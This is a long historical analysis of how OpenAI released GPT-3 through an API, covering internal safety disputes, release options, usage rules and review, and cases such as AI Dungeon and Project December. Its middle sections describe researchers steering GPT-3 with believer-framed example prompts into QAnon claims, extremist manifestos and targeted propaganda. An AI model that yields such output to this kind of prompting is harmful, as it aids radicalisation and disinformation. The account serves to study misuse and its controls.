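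But she described a shift from research to products, and an exploratory researcher with no interest in safety could have made the same complaint if Applied had taken computing power from an experiment. Her evidence also included no example of a release between 2020 and 2022 that safety staff would have handled differently. Under cross-examination she said that computing power was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", almost the opposite of the view behind Amodei's work on GPT-3. She also conceded, as her "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. This damaged Musk's case more than it helped OpenAI's, because OpenAI could be safer than xAI and still have ignored its own staff.

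Some people who cared about safety stayed at OpenAI and defended it. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reported that several witnesses disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. One of them, the company's "chief futurist", testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety. An employee has obvious reasons to defend his employer, and a story about Musk's temper reveals little about GPT-3. Still, such testimony partly balances a record that draws more heavily on people who lost arguments, left and talked to journalists.

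The labels also obscure how people changed sides. In Hao's account of the 2020 break, Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman against Amodei. By 2023, she places him among those who feared AI and wanted to slow down, and he voted to remove Altman. Readers who know only his later position could easily and mistakenly assume that a safety faction had always existed at the top of OpenAI.

The labels do explain why the groups left the same meetings with opposite complaints. Safety researchers believed that Altman consulted them for show, after he had made the real decision. People in Applied thought the researchers' objections were performative, or so absolute that no product could satisfy them. Both complaints arose over GPT-3, and both could be true. If executives expected researchers to object to every launch, they had little reason to consult them early, which left the researchers little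 to propose except stopping the launch.

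## Choosing how to release GPT-3

OpenAI's commercial API began as a tool for its own researchers. The main source for its early history is Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation that draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, some with pseudonymous OpenAI employees. One employee, "Cameron", dated the first version to about January 2020. Researchers had noticed that they learned more about their biggest models when more colleagues tried them, so they built a service for use across the company. People soon realised it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI also had an agreement with Microsoft, and Cameron said that showing the company could make money would help that relationship.

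By spring 2020 OpenAI had a working interface to GPT-3 but still had to decide whether to let outsiders use the model, and on what terms.

### What OpenAI could have done

GPT-3's size affected every option for releasing it. VentureBeat's report on the launch cited estimates of more than $12 million for training and more than 350 gigabytes of memory to hold the model. No single graphics processor then had nearly that much memory, so anyone running GPT-3 had to split it across several. Connor Leahy, a leading member of EleutherAI, a research collective that tried to reproduce the model, told Shevlane that the necessary hardware would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Electricity was cheap by comparison. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text could take about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents. These costs favoured having one large operator serve many customers.

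| Option | Revenue | Misuse | Outside research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | None directly | Outsiders cannot abuse the model, though a published paper helps them build their own | Outsiders depend on what OpenAI publishes |
| Publish the weights at once | Weak, because others can offer the same model | OpenAI cannot withdraw the model or see how people use it | Full access for anyone who can afford to run it |
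| Publish the weights in stages | Weak once the largest model is out | Smaller models give some warning, but no step is reversible | Full access, to the smaller models first |
| Sell access through an API | Fees from customers | OpenAI can monitor use and cut customers off | Researchers can test the model's output but cannot examine its insides |

OpenAI could realistically have kept GPT-3 internal. Doing so would also have suited Amodei's plan to build quickly and use the lead to make the model safe. DeepMind, Huawei, and Microsoft together with Nvidia later trained similar models for research and kept them private. But OpenAI would have earned nothing from a very expensive experiment, and only its own employees would have been looking for faults.

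OpenAI could easily have staged the release of GPT-3, publishing the smaller models first as it had with GPT-2, because Brown and colleagues had trained eight versions, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. Shevlane considers size a crude way to control use, since a smaller model is worse at most tasks, harmful or not.

With an API, a developer can allow one use of a model, such as a grammar checker, refuse another, such as a propaganda generator, and reverse either decision later. "Robin", apparently a member of OpenAI's policy team, told Shevlane that the API followed up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". Others had rebuilt GPT-2 within months, but GPT-3 took far more computing power to train, which left OpenAI in a stronger position. Robin thought that a laboratory that spends millions on a model and then uploads the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use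 it.

### What the GPT-3 paper said about risk

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, months after the model was ready. According to Cameron, the delay was one of the few precautions the company could take against speeding up the race to AGI. The wait was nerve-racking because a rival might have published first. The researchers also tried not to attract attention. Cameron described filling a "big, dull paper" with graphs and interdisciplinary analysis. The paper gave little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing, and OpenAI published no blog post about it.

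This is the clearest sign that fear of advanced AI changed a date in GPT-3's release. But Cameron does not say who asked for the delay, and concedes that because the delay was only months, "it doesn't really count".

Brown and colleagues expected better language models to help with any harmful activity that depends on writing, such as misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays and abuse of legal processes. They called GPT-3's ability to write several convincing paragraphs "a concerning milestone". They also considered who would want to misuse it and whether doing so would be worth the effort.

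To assess the threat from less skilled attackers, OpenAI's staff had continued to monitor forums where people discuss fraud, malware and misinformation. Talk of misusing language models had risen and fallen with press coverage. Since the spring of 2019 they had found fewer experiments and no successful deployments, so they judged that this group posed no immediate threat. They also saw unreliable output as an obstacle to misuse. For example, if a disinformation bot writes sensibly 99% of the time, its operator still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how many posts the operation can produce.

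The point about the bot is persuasive, but the evidence from the forums is weaker. Those attackers had been able to experiment with GPT-2 and similar models, and their lack of success was a reason for some confidence about those models. But GPT-3 was far more capable, so attackers might succeed with it where they had failed before.

Brown and colleagues also put a number on GPT-3's tendency to expect men in most of the 388 occupations they tested. For each occupation they compared the probability that a female word would come next with the probability of a male one, then averaged the logarithms of the ratios:

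average bias = (1/388) × Σ log [P(female word) / P(male word)]

An average of zero would mean no overall leaning. For plain openings such as "The detective was a", the average was −1.11. If the logarithms are natural ones, a female word was typically about a third as likely as a male word. When the researchers described the worker as "competent", the average fell to −2.14, which would make a female word about an eighth as likely as a male one. With "incompetent", the average was −1.15, almost the same as for the plain openings.

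Two further tests examined the words GPT-3 used about different racial and religious groups. Brown and colleagues had seven sizes of the model generate text about race, and in five of them the words near "Black" had the lowest sentiment score. They cautioned that their prompts had made the models write about race, and that a passage about slavery would score low whatever view it expressed. They also found that "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often near Islam than near other religions.

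None of this was advice about a release. Brown and colleagues hoped to work on misuse with other developers and called for more research into reducing bias, but their risk section does not compare an API with published weights. OpenAI staff could have cited the finding that the threat was not immediate to argue for launching, or the results on bias to argue for waiting. The paper is good evidence that safety staff analysed the model before customers had it, but it does not show that their analysis affected the release decision.

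### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI announced the API on 11 June 2020 and gave three reasons for not publishing the models instead:

- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used them. An API would open them to smaller businesses.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse. It was hard to predict what people would do with the models, so it felt "inherently safer" to start with an API and widen access over time.

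Brockman, Murati and Peter Welinder, later OpenAI's head of product, signed the announcement. Amodei, Clark and Brundage had signed the GPT-2 announcement but did not sign this one. That fits with Applied making the decision, although it doesn't prove that nobody consulted them.

OpenAI revised the post's questions and answers on 18 September 2020, so the surviving text is not exactly what it published in June. The three reasons do date from the launch. On launch day, VentureBeat quoted the third almost in full, along with OpenAI's hope of reaching smaller businesses, and reported that revenue would support research, safety and policy. The post's description of how OpenAI screened applications is harder to date.

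Only the first and third reasons explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself. The second, the cost of running the model, was a good argument for offering an API, but OpenAI could have done that and also published the weights for anyone with enough hardware. When OpenAI explained the decision again to a US government agency in 2024, it quoted the first and third reasons and left out the second.

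The second reason also weakens the third a little. If few organisations could run GPT-3, a small-time spammer could have done little with the weights. But a hostile state could still have run the model, as could a company that wanted to offer it to everyone without rules, and OpenAI could not have stopped either of them.

### The dispute inside the company

The argument was about whether to let customers use GPT-3 at all in 2020. Everyone in the accounts of it seems to have accepted that OpenAI would not publish the weights. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's book, Altman was increasingly worried about corporate espionage, he restricted access to the company's data, and he argued that it was time to limit both publications and releases because the models might become dangerous.

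According to Hao, the safety group wanted more testing before the API launched, and GPT-3's skill at writing code added to the group's worries about the API. OpenAI launched it in June anyway. The group kept asking for tighter controls after the launch, but managers largely overruled them.

The safety group failed to stop the product or visibly delay it, and OpenAI rejected most of the group's later requests. The group may have had some effect on how the product was launched. OpenAI chose a private beta over general availability and explained that it could not anticipate all the consequences, which is close to what the safety researchers had been arguing. But software companies often start with a small beta to find bugs and limit the load on their servers. Crediting the group with this restriction would require evidence that OpenAI had earlier planned a wider launch, or that somebody had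 asked for a narrower one.

Cameron recalls that OpenAI's researchers had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, but that outside users soon got much better results by designing better prompts. The safety researchers could have cited this as evidence that OpenAI had released a model without knowing what it could do, and Applied could have answered that the company would have taken much longer to find out by itself.

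The demonstrations of code also ended the attempt to avoid publicity for GPT-3. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets about the model from 12 to 22 July 2020 and found that the most popular came from early users showing it writing working software. Web searches for GPT-3 peaked that month. OpenAI's researchers had tried to keep attention away from the paper, but Applied needed publicity for its product. According to the study guide, the API set off a rush of interest in large language models at Google, Facebook and Huawei, among others. For anyone who feared a race, this was a harm that OpenAI could not undo by closing a customer's account.

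Leahy, who also feared a race, thought the API people were quarrelling over was less dangerous than the GPT-3 paper. He said 99.9% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the results showed everyone that making models much larger worked. The figure is rhetorical, but the argument is serious, because a competitor needed to know that the method worked more than it needed access to OpenAI's servers.

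By March 2020 relations among the executives were so tense that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another, according to Hagey and Jin's article in To Vima. Amodei's colleagues were already quarrelling with him, so personal distrust would probably have made them less receptive to a warning from him about the API.

### The licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services. API customers would keep their access. Microsoft called the licence exclusive, and according to Shevlane, Microsoft was the only company besides OpenAI to have the model itself.

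The Microsoft licence is a useful test of OpenAI's third reason. OpenAI could see the text that API customers sent and received, and could end their service. With Microsoft, it had to rely much more on a contract and on Microsoft's own care. OpenAI's short announcement of the licence mentioned no safety conditions. Licensing the model was still far less risky than putting the weights online, because Microsoft was a known company with a reputation to protect and a strong incentive to prevent a leak. But the licence showed that OpenAI would give up some direct control for an important partner.

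The deal also fitted the licensing plan OpenAI had announced in 2019, so the experience of the API's first three months probably had little to do with the deal.

### The case for open weights

Academics objected that OpenAI had made an important scientific object private. BigScience, an international project organised by the AI company Hugging Face, complained that many universities had no access to models such as GPT-3. Even those with access lacked the training data and the copies of the model that developers save during training. BigScience argued that without these, researchers could not answer important questions about bias, limitations and environmental effects.

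Leahy argued for openness on safety grounds. He had earlier decided not to share his own version of GPT-2, but he wanted outsiders to have GPT-3's weights so that they could do interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. He thought future models could be very dangerous and that nobody could control them without understanding them in this way. EleutherAI did such research on its own models, training small programs to detect qualities such as rudeness from a model's internal signals. It found that the programs worked better on later layers until the last, where their performance collapsed. Nobody could have repeated the experiment through OpenAI's API, because it did not expose those signals.

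OpenAI responded with an academic access programme, which gave selected researchers free use of the API. Its early partners were the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. By September 2020 the programme had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI was admitting a "very limited number", giving priority to work on fairness and representation. About four months after the launch, Cameron told Shevlane that more than 15 universities were taking part. One research group had briefly become the API's third-biggest user, and OpenAI had to tell it that its free experiments were costing a lot of money.

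Outsiders did learn a good deal through the API. Shevlane lists studies in which researchers used it to document GPT-3's bias against Muslims, test how truthfully it answered questions, and measure its performance on school mathematics. Robin argued that interpretability research lost little, because researchers still understood so little about smaller models that were already public. That was a fair point in 2021, but Brown and colleagues had built GPT-3 because larger models could do things that smaller ones did badly, and researchers needed to look inside a large model to explain those abilities.

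Researchers also lacked full independence from OpenAI. Until November 2021, they needed its approval to study its model, and it set the priorities for free access. Cameron said OpenAI left much of the choice of research to the universities, but academics still had to worry about quotas. One told Shevlane about a student who had to decide each month which experiments to run on the largest model.

Leahy admitted that an API was in some ways more open than a model file few people could run. When EleutherAI published a model with 2.7 billion parameters, about a sixty-fifth of GPT-3's size, people complained that it was still too big for them to use.

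### How long GPT-3 stayed ahead

| Date | Openly available model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | EleutherAI's GPT-J | 6 billion |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion |
| July 2022 | BigScience's BLOOM | 176 billion |

Cameron had described OpenAI's lead as "a year, at best". Nobody published a model of GPT-3's size for general download until just over two years after the API's launch, though Meta had offered researchers a 175-billion-parameter model on request in May 2022.

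A lack of computing power caused much of the delay. EleutherAI first used free time on Google's chips, but Google could not provide enough for a model as large as GPT-3, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up on building one that size. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company that was moving into cloud computing, then offered to buy hardware and let EleutherAI train on it, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware. Leahy also said the engineering was difficult enough that he could not have done it alone, though five to ten good engineers could manage it.

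In March 2021 Clark, OpenAI's former policy chief, criticised Google for supporting this effort. He found it odd that Google published principles for responsible AI while helping others release a kind of model with obvious ethical problems. He no longer worked for the company selling GPT-3, so his criticism suggests that he sincerely believed the misuse argument. But he was not disinterested, since he had helped found Anthropic.

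### Separating safety from commerce

The API both earned money and let OpenAI control misuse, so OpenAI's decision to release GPT-3 through an API is weak evidence for either motive. Shevlane allows that the protection against misuse may have been a side benefit of a business strategy. Cameron mentioned no proposal from the policy researchers when describing how the research tool became a product.

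Competitors' behaviour also suggests that OpenAI would have kept the weights private even without safety staff. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel trained similar models and sold access to them through APIs too. But both companies adopted usage guidelines very like OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's name in its terms of use linked to OpenAI's Charter, apparently because somebody had copied from OpenAI and missed the links. Robin said OpenAI had published its documentation partly to influence how others governed their models. If so, its policy staff may have had more effect on the rules that came with an API, at OpenAI and elsewhere, than on the decision to offer one.

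Once BLOOM was released, anyone could download a model of similar size to GPT-3, so withholding GPT-3 prevented less misuse, but the model still had commercial value to OpenAI. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. This fits a commercial motive better than a concern about misuse, though a cautious developer could also have kept them private if it thought GPT-3 was more capable than BLOOM.

Giving academics free access cost OpenAI some money, but it also helped OpenAI answer critics and produced useful research. Turning away paying customers whose applications looked dangerous would be stronger evidence that OpenAI cared about safety, and the API let OpenAI do that from the first day.

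## Reviewing applications and writing usage rules

OpenAI needed written rules for deciding which customers to refuse, and people to apply them. Safety staff did this work every day, which gave them more direct authority over what reached the public than they had over the launch.

### From an access request to a live product

Developers had to ask to join the private beta and wait for an invitation until OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list in November. Once admitted, they could try out GPT-3 on their own, but OpenAI had to review and approve any product that served its output to more than five people, even if all of them were colleagues testing it.

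OpenAI expected developers to read its use-case guidelines before applying. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a handbook for programmers, quotes the underlying definition of safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause physical, psychological, or social harm". The harms OpenAI listed included death, distress and misinformation. The definition was broad enough for a reviewer to object to almost anything. Tingiris warned readers that OpenAI judged every app individually, so developers had to apply to find out whether theirs would be allowed.

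Developers applied through a form called the Pre-Launch Review Request. OpenAI asked for a description of the app in no more than five lines, its main use, its likely users, and the maximum amount of text a user could enter and receive. It also asked for a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing how the app responded to several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. The video was a sensible test but a weak one, because developers chose the bad input and could rehearse it.

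Developers also asked for a quota of tokens, the pieces of words that OpenAI uses to measure text. A hundred dollars bought just under 1.7 million tokens from davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, or about ten times as many from a smaller version, curie. Customers paid only for the tokens they used, and the quota capped how many an app could use. This limited the damage if a reviewer had misjudged the app, and customers whose apps became popular had to ask for more.

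OpenAI also asked how the developer would prevent misuse. It suggested limits on how fast users could send requests, a content filter, monitoring, a person to check the output, and a notice that a machine had written it. It also suggested limits on length, but later found that they did little. OpenAI aimed to reply to applications within two working days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

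OpenAI continued its supervision after approving an application. It required most customers to run its filter for profanity, hate speech and sexual content. In its launch post, OpenAI said it would end access for uses that caused harm or were intended to, such as harassment, spam, radicalisation, deliberate deception and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It would also cut off an app that did too little to stop its users from misusing it, so even a well-meaning developer could lose access.

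People who only wanted to publish GPT-3's writing faced lighter rules. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which came later, required them to check each piece by hand, put their own name to it and disclose the AI's part in it. OpenAI supplied a sentence they could print for the disclosure.

By March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading one day's output at 250 words a minute would have taken 37,500 people an eight-hour day. Reviewers could judge a product's design in advance, but after that they depended on software to detect how people used it.

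### Why open-ended writing was riskier

Reviewers paid particular attention to how open-ended an app was, because OpenAI was concerned about products that let users easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A reviewer can imagine most of the ways an app with one narrow job will go wrong, but an app that passes any request straight to GPT-3 has the same risks as GPT-3 itself. Its developer has in effect given the public access to a model that OpenAI had restricted.

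Two apps show how this worked. The first resembles GPT Answers, the example that Tingiris builds in his book and checks against the guidelines in Packt's *Addressing potential approval issues*. Like GPT Answers, it only answers questions, but its developer also restricts it to one company's product manuals. The second is an invented service that writes social media posts on any subject. The answers to OpenAI's five questions are illustrative.

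| OpenAI's question | Answering questions about manuals | Writing posts on any subject |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a supported use? | Probably | Doubtful, since the posts could be spam or astroturfing |
| How open-ended is it? | Short questions and short answers on one subject | Any prompt, and as many posts as the user wants |
| How risky is it? | A wrong answer could mislead a customer | One user could flood a website with deceptive posts |
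| How will the developer deal with misuse? | Reject questions on other subjects and filter the answers | A filter would miss polite lies, so the service needs a cap on volume and a person to approve each post |
| Who are the users? | Customers of a known company | Anyone who signs up |

A reviewer would probably approve the first app and ask for changes to the second. Its developer could, for example, limit it to advertisements for small shops, with at most twenty drafts a day and no automatic posting. That would make it safer but much less useful to some honest customers. OpenAI had advertised the API as something people could try on "virtually any English language task", but its reviewers had to ask developers to give up much of that generality.

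### What researchers got GPT-3 to write

OpenAI let outside researchers test some of the dangers its rules addressed. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute got access to GPT-3 through the academic access programme, and McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) reported the results that September in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. The researchers had earlier made GPT-2 write extremist manifestos by training it on real ones for 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, after which everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. They only had to write a prompt to get GPT-3 to produce manifestos.

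The researchers first asked GPT-3 plain questions about QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret cabal that Donald Trump would defeat. Its answers were mostly neutral and accurate. When asked whether "Q" was really a military intelligence official, it replied that there was no evidence of this. They then put a few question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view at the top of the prompt and asked the same questions. This time GPT-3 answered yes, and described Q as a government insider exposing the "Deep State".

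GPT-3 could also continue a thread from a neo-Nazi forum in the voices of several users and invent new threads in the same style. Given two real antisemitic comments in Russian, it wrote more of them, with some grammatical mistakes. From only the opening paragraph of a mass shooter's manifesto, it wrote manifestos for several other ideologies.

McGuffie and Newhouse printed only results from their first or second attempt at a prompt, which limits cherry-picking, but they chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. They did not report success rates or show the text to potential recruits. Their study is good evidence that extremists with access to GPT-3 would need little skill to use it, but much weaker evidence that its output would radicalise anyone. They called OpenAI's precautions strong and worried more about copies of the model that had no precautions. If a few lines of text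 could make GPT-3 produce propaganda, controlling who had access to it mattered a great deal.

OpenAI gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, free access to GPT-3, which CSET used to study disinformation. In May 2021, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reported on six tasks in which people wrote the prompts and could select or edit GPT-3's output. GPT-3 was best at producing many short messages on one theme, such as tweets denying climate change, and needed little help. It easily imitated QAnon's cryptic posts. Within minutes, a person working with GPT-3 could write messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups, and GPT-3 used stereotypes and racist language in them.

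GPT-3 was less reliable at writing longer texts. When the researchers gave it headlines from three newspapers and asked for matching articles, their classifier recognised only 52% of the New York Times imitations. Fine-tuning made the results more consistent, even with the older GPT-2.

CSET also measured persuasion by showing survey respondents short GPT-3 messages, chosen by the researchers, about withdrawing from Afghanistan and about sanctions on China. The share of respondents who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read five messages against them. According to IFLScience, readers found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, rising to 70% when a message matched their politics. The researchers had selected the messages, but a real propagandist would also select the best ones. Survey answers don't establish a lasting change of mind. A later experiment also supports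 CSET's conclusion. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3's propaganda persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda from Iran or Russia.

CSET thought the best defence was to go after the fake accounts that spread such messages, since the text itself is hard to tell from human writing. OpenAI could not see those accounts. It could see a customer requesting ten tweets against sanctions, but a legitimate campaign group might request the same thing. This is a good reason to ban a whole category of use instead of judging each text, though a ban also stops honest campaigners from using the tool. By November 2021 the guidelines prohibited political content, along with sexual, violent and hateful content, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*.

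Propaganda was a smaller part of the problem than OpenAI had assumed when it wrote the rules. In its 2022 post on misuse, OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of people from abusing GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common. Its examples were advertisements for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

### AI Dungeon

The worst early failure came from a customer OpenAI had promoted, the Utah start-up Latitude. In its text adventure, AI Dungeon, players typed whatever they wanted their character to do and a language model continued the story. The game started on GPT-2 in December 2019 and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020, after OpenAI gave Latitude early access. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI exempted Latitude from the filters it required of most customers.

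OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act at once. On 26 April Latitude switched on a test filter without telling players, according to Utah Business. The filter worked badly. Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set it off, and Latitude's software banned some people by mistake. Latitude also had staff read flagged stories, including private ones. Many players used the game to write erotica about adults and felt that Latitude was spying on them. They grew angrier when one player revealed a security flaw, since fixed, that had left every story open to outsiders. He had downloaded several hundred thousand stories and found that 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting sexually explicit content.

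Latitude's account differs from OpenAI's. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it noticed players publishing such stories in early 2021 and itself raised the matter with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if Latitude saw the published stories and OpenAI's monitoring found the private ones. Both companies can be faulted, because players had been warning in posts since the game's first months that it sometimes put children into sexual scenes. OpenAI could have learned of the problem before it supplied the stronger model.

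Latitude also says that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit this material, which implies that the earlier rules had not explicitly banned it. That fits OpenAI's admission in 2022 that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Latitude says it then had to either build its own filter quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games.

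Some of the banned players had not written the offending passages. Players discovered unsafe text in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, which still produced such scenes. Latitude concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe text. OpenAI has conceded something close to this, saying that it thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project while building it and filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have. Review and filtering were therefore attempts to contain a problem that began in training, before there were any customers.

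Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, gave the fullest account by a member of the safety staff in a New York Times essay in October 2025. He wrote that his team had discovered a crisis in spring 2021. The stories included sexual encounters with children and violent abductions. Users often started these scenes, but sometimes the AI steered the story toward them. He also cited an analysis in which more than 30% of players' conversations were lewd. This is probably the player's analysis that Wired described, so the two figures are probably not separate evidence.

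Adler wrote that OpenAI spent months deciding where to draw the line and then banned erotic uses altogether. He had no objection to erotica as such, but staff had seen users become intensely attached to chatbots, and sexual conversations seemed risky for people with mental health problems. He published this to criticise OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations for adults, so he had a reason to stress the dangers. OpenAI dropped that plan in March 2026, according to InsideHook's *OpenAI Won’t Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot*.

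Almost any company would have acted against sexual stories about children, with or without a safety team. The wider ban is better evidence that safety staff had influence, because it ruled out erotica, a popular and legal use by adults. But it only kept OpenAI's own model from being used for erotica, and players could still carry on. Techdirt reported that in August 2021 OpenAI and Latitude agreed that when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would pass it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Latitude stopped reading players' stories that month and later changed its main supplier.

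### Project December

Project December was a much smaller service, and OpenAI's case against it was less obvious. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, built it in August 2020 and let the public chat with GPT-3 for five dollars. He had no right to use his GPT-3 access. Fagone (2021) reported in *The Jessica Simulation* that one of Rohrer's Twitter followers had sent him a login for the private beta. Users could talk to ready-made characters such as Samantha, a friendly companion, or create their own with a short description and a sample of the character's speech.

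In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used it to imitate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. He gave it a few of her old messages and a paragraph about her, and his first conversation with the chatbot lasted ten hours. He knew he was talking to software. Over the following months he felt calmer and less guilty about having survived her, and he gave the chatbot some of the credit. One of his fiancée's sisters doubted that this was a healthy way to cope. She asked whether a user would have to grieve a second time if the AI became unavailable.

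Fagone's story appeared in the San Francisco Chronicle in July 2021. OpenAI did not offer anyone for an interview. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, Rohrer then asked for a larger quota so that more people could use the service, which led OpenAI to examine the service. OpenAI acknowledged that some users had found it valuable, but said it broke the guidelines in many ways. OpenAI's conditions were that Rohrer stop users from creating their own characters, filter sensitive topics, and monitor conversations for toxic language.

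Rohrer refused. Just before the closure, he told CodeNewbie, a podcast for programmers, that the monitoring was a gross violation of privacy and that users should decide for themselves what to type. He said OpenAI had given him examples of what it feared, including a chatbot that tells a depressed user to commit suicide and one that tells an undecided voter whom to vote for. He found the second example silly. According to NDTV, OpenAI gave him the choice of diluting the project or closing it, and then told him he could no longer use its technology. His access ended in September 2021.

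The first of those fears was serious, because a service that invites lonely and bereaved people to confide in a machine will attract some who are suicidal, and without monitoring nobody would know if a conversation went wrong. But OpenAI had no evidence that Project December had hurt anyone, at least none that Rohrer or the press reported, and closing it risked the second loss that the sister had worried about. OpenAI could have required the service to show a warning and respond to talk of suicide, without restricting the characters. That would have protected privacy better but caught fewer problems.

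The case also shows how much enforcement depended on OpenAI noticing violations. Rohrer said the service had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar", and it ran for about a year while OpenAI's rules required a review before launch. A reviewer eventually noticed it because of the quota, but the initial check on who could use the API had failed because somebody had shared a password. Rohrer could still run Project December after OpenAI's refusal, because he had already connected it to GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-J, neither of which required OpenAI's permission.

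### Who applied the rules, and who could overrule them

The people who ran the system are easier to identify than those who drafted each rule. Adler's product safety team handled AI Dungeon. The review form gave an email address for "safety specialists", and an employee with the username rosiecam told developers on OpenAI's forum that she had joined to improve their dealings with that team. She was apparently Rosie Campbell, who testified at the Musk trial five years later. Adler also signed the 2022 post on misuse, together with Brundage, Agarwal, Krueger, Katie Mayer, Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The mix of signatories suggests that policy research and daily enforcement had become closely connected.

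In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked for samples of applications that had passed. Campbell replied that the review was mainly about safety and that the team tried to explain refusals so that developers could fix their products. Another developer feared that customers would lose interest while he dealt with every concern on the form. A third pointed out that OpenAI limited how much text users could submit for summarising, but that they might get the same summary by uploading a document as a file and asking questions about it. He could not tell whether the file counted as user input, or whether such grey areas usually led to approval or refusal.

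Clearer rules would have helped honest developers plan, but also shown dishonest ones what to avoid saying. In 2022, OpenAI said it was still looking for requirements that dealt with the risks without "excessive friction".

In this system, the safety staff could turn down a customer's product, demand changes to its design, keep its quota low and press for its closure. On the scale of influence used for the releases, these actions count as design changes, delays and sometimes stops. Each applied to only one product at a time, and they cost OpenAI revenue.

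Neither the review form nor OpenAI's posts of 2020 and 2022 name anyone who could reverse a reviewer's decision. Murati, as head of Applied, and Altman presumably could have. OpenAI allowed Latitude to operate without the standard filter, and it would have been tempting to make an exception for a prominent customer that brought good publicity. No available account records who agreed to this or whether the safety staff objected. When the scandal broke, Altman made the public statement himself, calling it an easy decision and "not the future for AI that any of us want".

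The reviewers could decide what customers such as start-ups built with GPT-3, but the review process gave them no say over what Microsoft did with its own licensed copy or when OpenAI would release its next model.

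## Deciding when to widen access

OpenAI had planned from the start to widen access to GPT-3, but its launch post did not say how quickly, or what it would need to know first. On 18 November 2021 it let developers try the model without an invitation. On 25 October 2022 it let them launch products without waiting for approval, and two weeks later it stopped asking them to register their products. It released ChatGPT on 30 November. OpenAI justified widening access mainly by saying that it had become better at detecting misuse, and it published some of the evidence.

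### The end of the waiting list

The waiting list had let OpenAI vet people before they could experiment with GPT-3. Without it, anyone in a supported country could sign up and start using the model. Finished products still needed approval. ITPro got no answer when it asked whether these reviews would continue, but OpenAI mentioned them in its announcement and was still reorganising them the following March.

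An honest start-up therefore faced much the same scrutiny as before. The change mattered more for someone who wanted GPT-3's text but had no product to launch, such as a spammer writing his own messages. The spammer would not have applied for a review, so OpenAI now had to catch him by monitoring his account.

OpenAI said its progress with safeguards had made the change possible. It named early InstructGPT models, a service that answered questions more truthfully, and a free content filter. The first two mainly helped honest customers. They did less to prevent abuse, since a model that is better at following instructions is also more useful to a spammer. The filter and the monitoring were more relevant to abuse, but OpenAI gave no figures for how much they caught.

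OpenAI also tightened its rules that week. Its new content guidelines prohibited hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. Making that distinction was one of the safeguards' more important functions. The ban was a cautious response to the AI Dungeon episode seven months earlier, and OpenAI lost some lawful business as a result.

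OpenAI also had commercial reasons to widen access. Peter Welinder, by then vice president of products and partnerships, spoke of the value that more developers could create, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Gets a Little Bit More Open*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* noted that Microsoft had just launched its own service for selling OpenAI's models to businesses. Keeping a long waiting list at OpenAI would have made little sense while its partner was looking for customers.

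### What OpenAI reported about misuse

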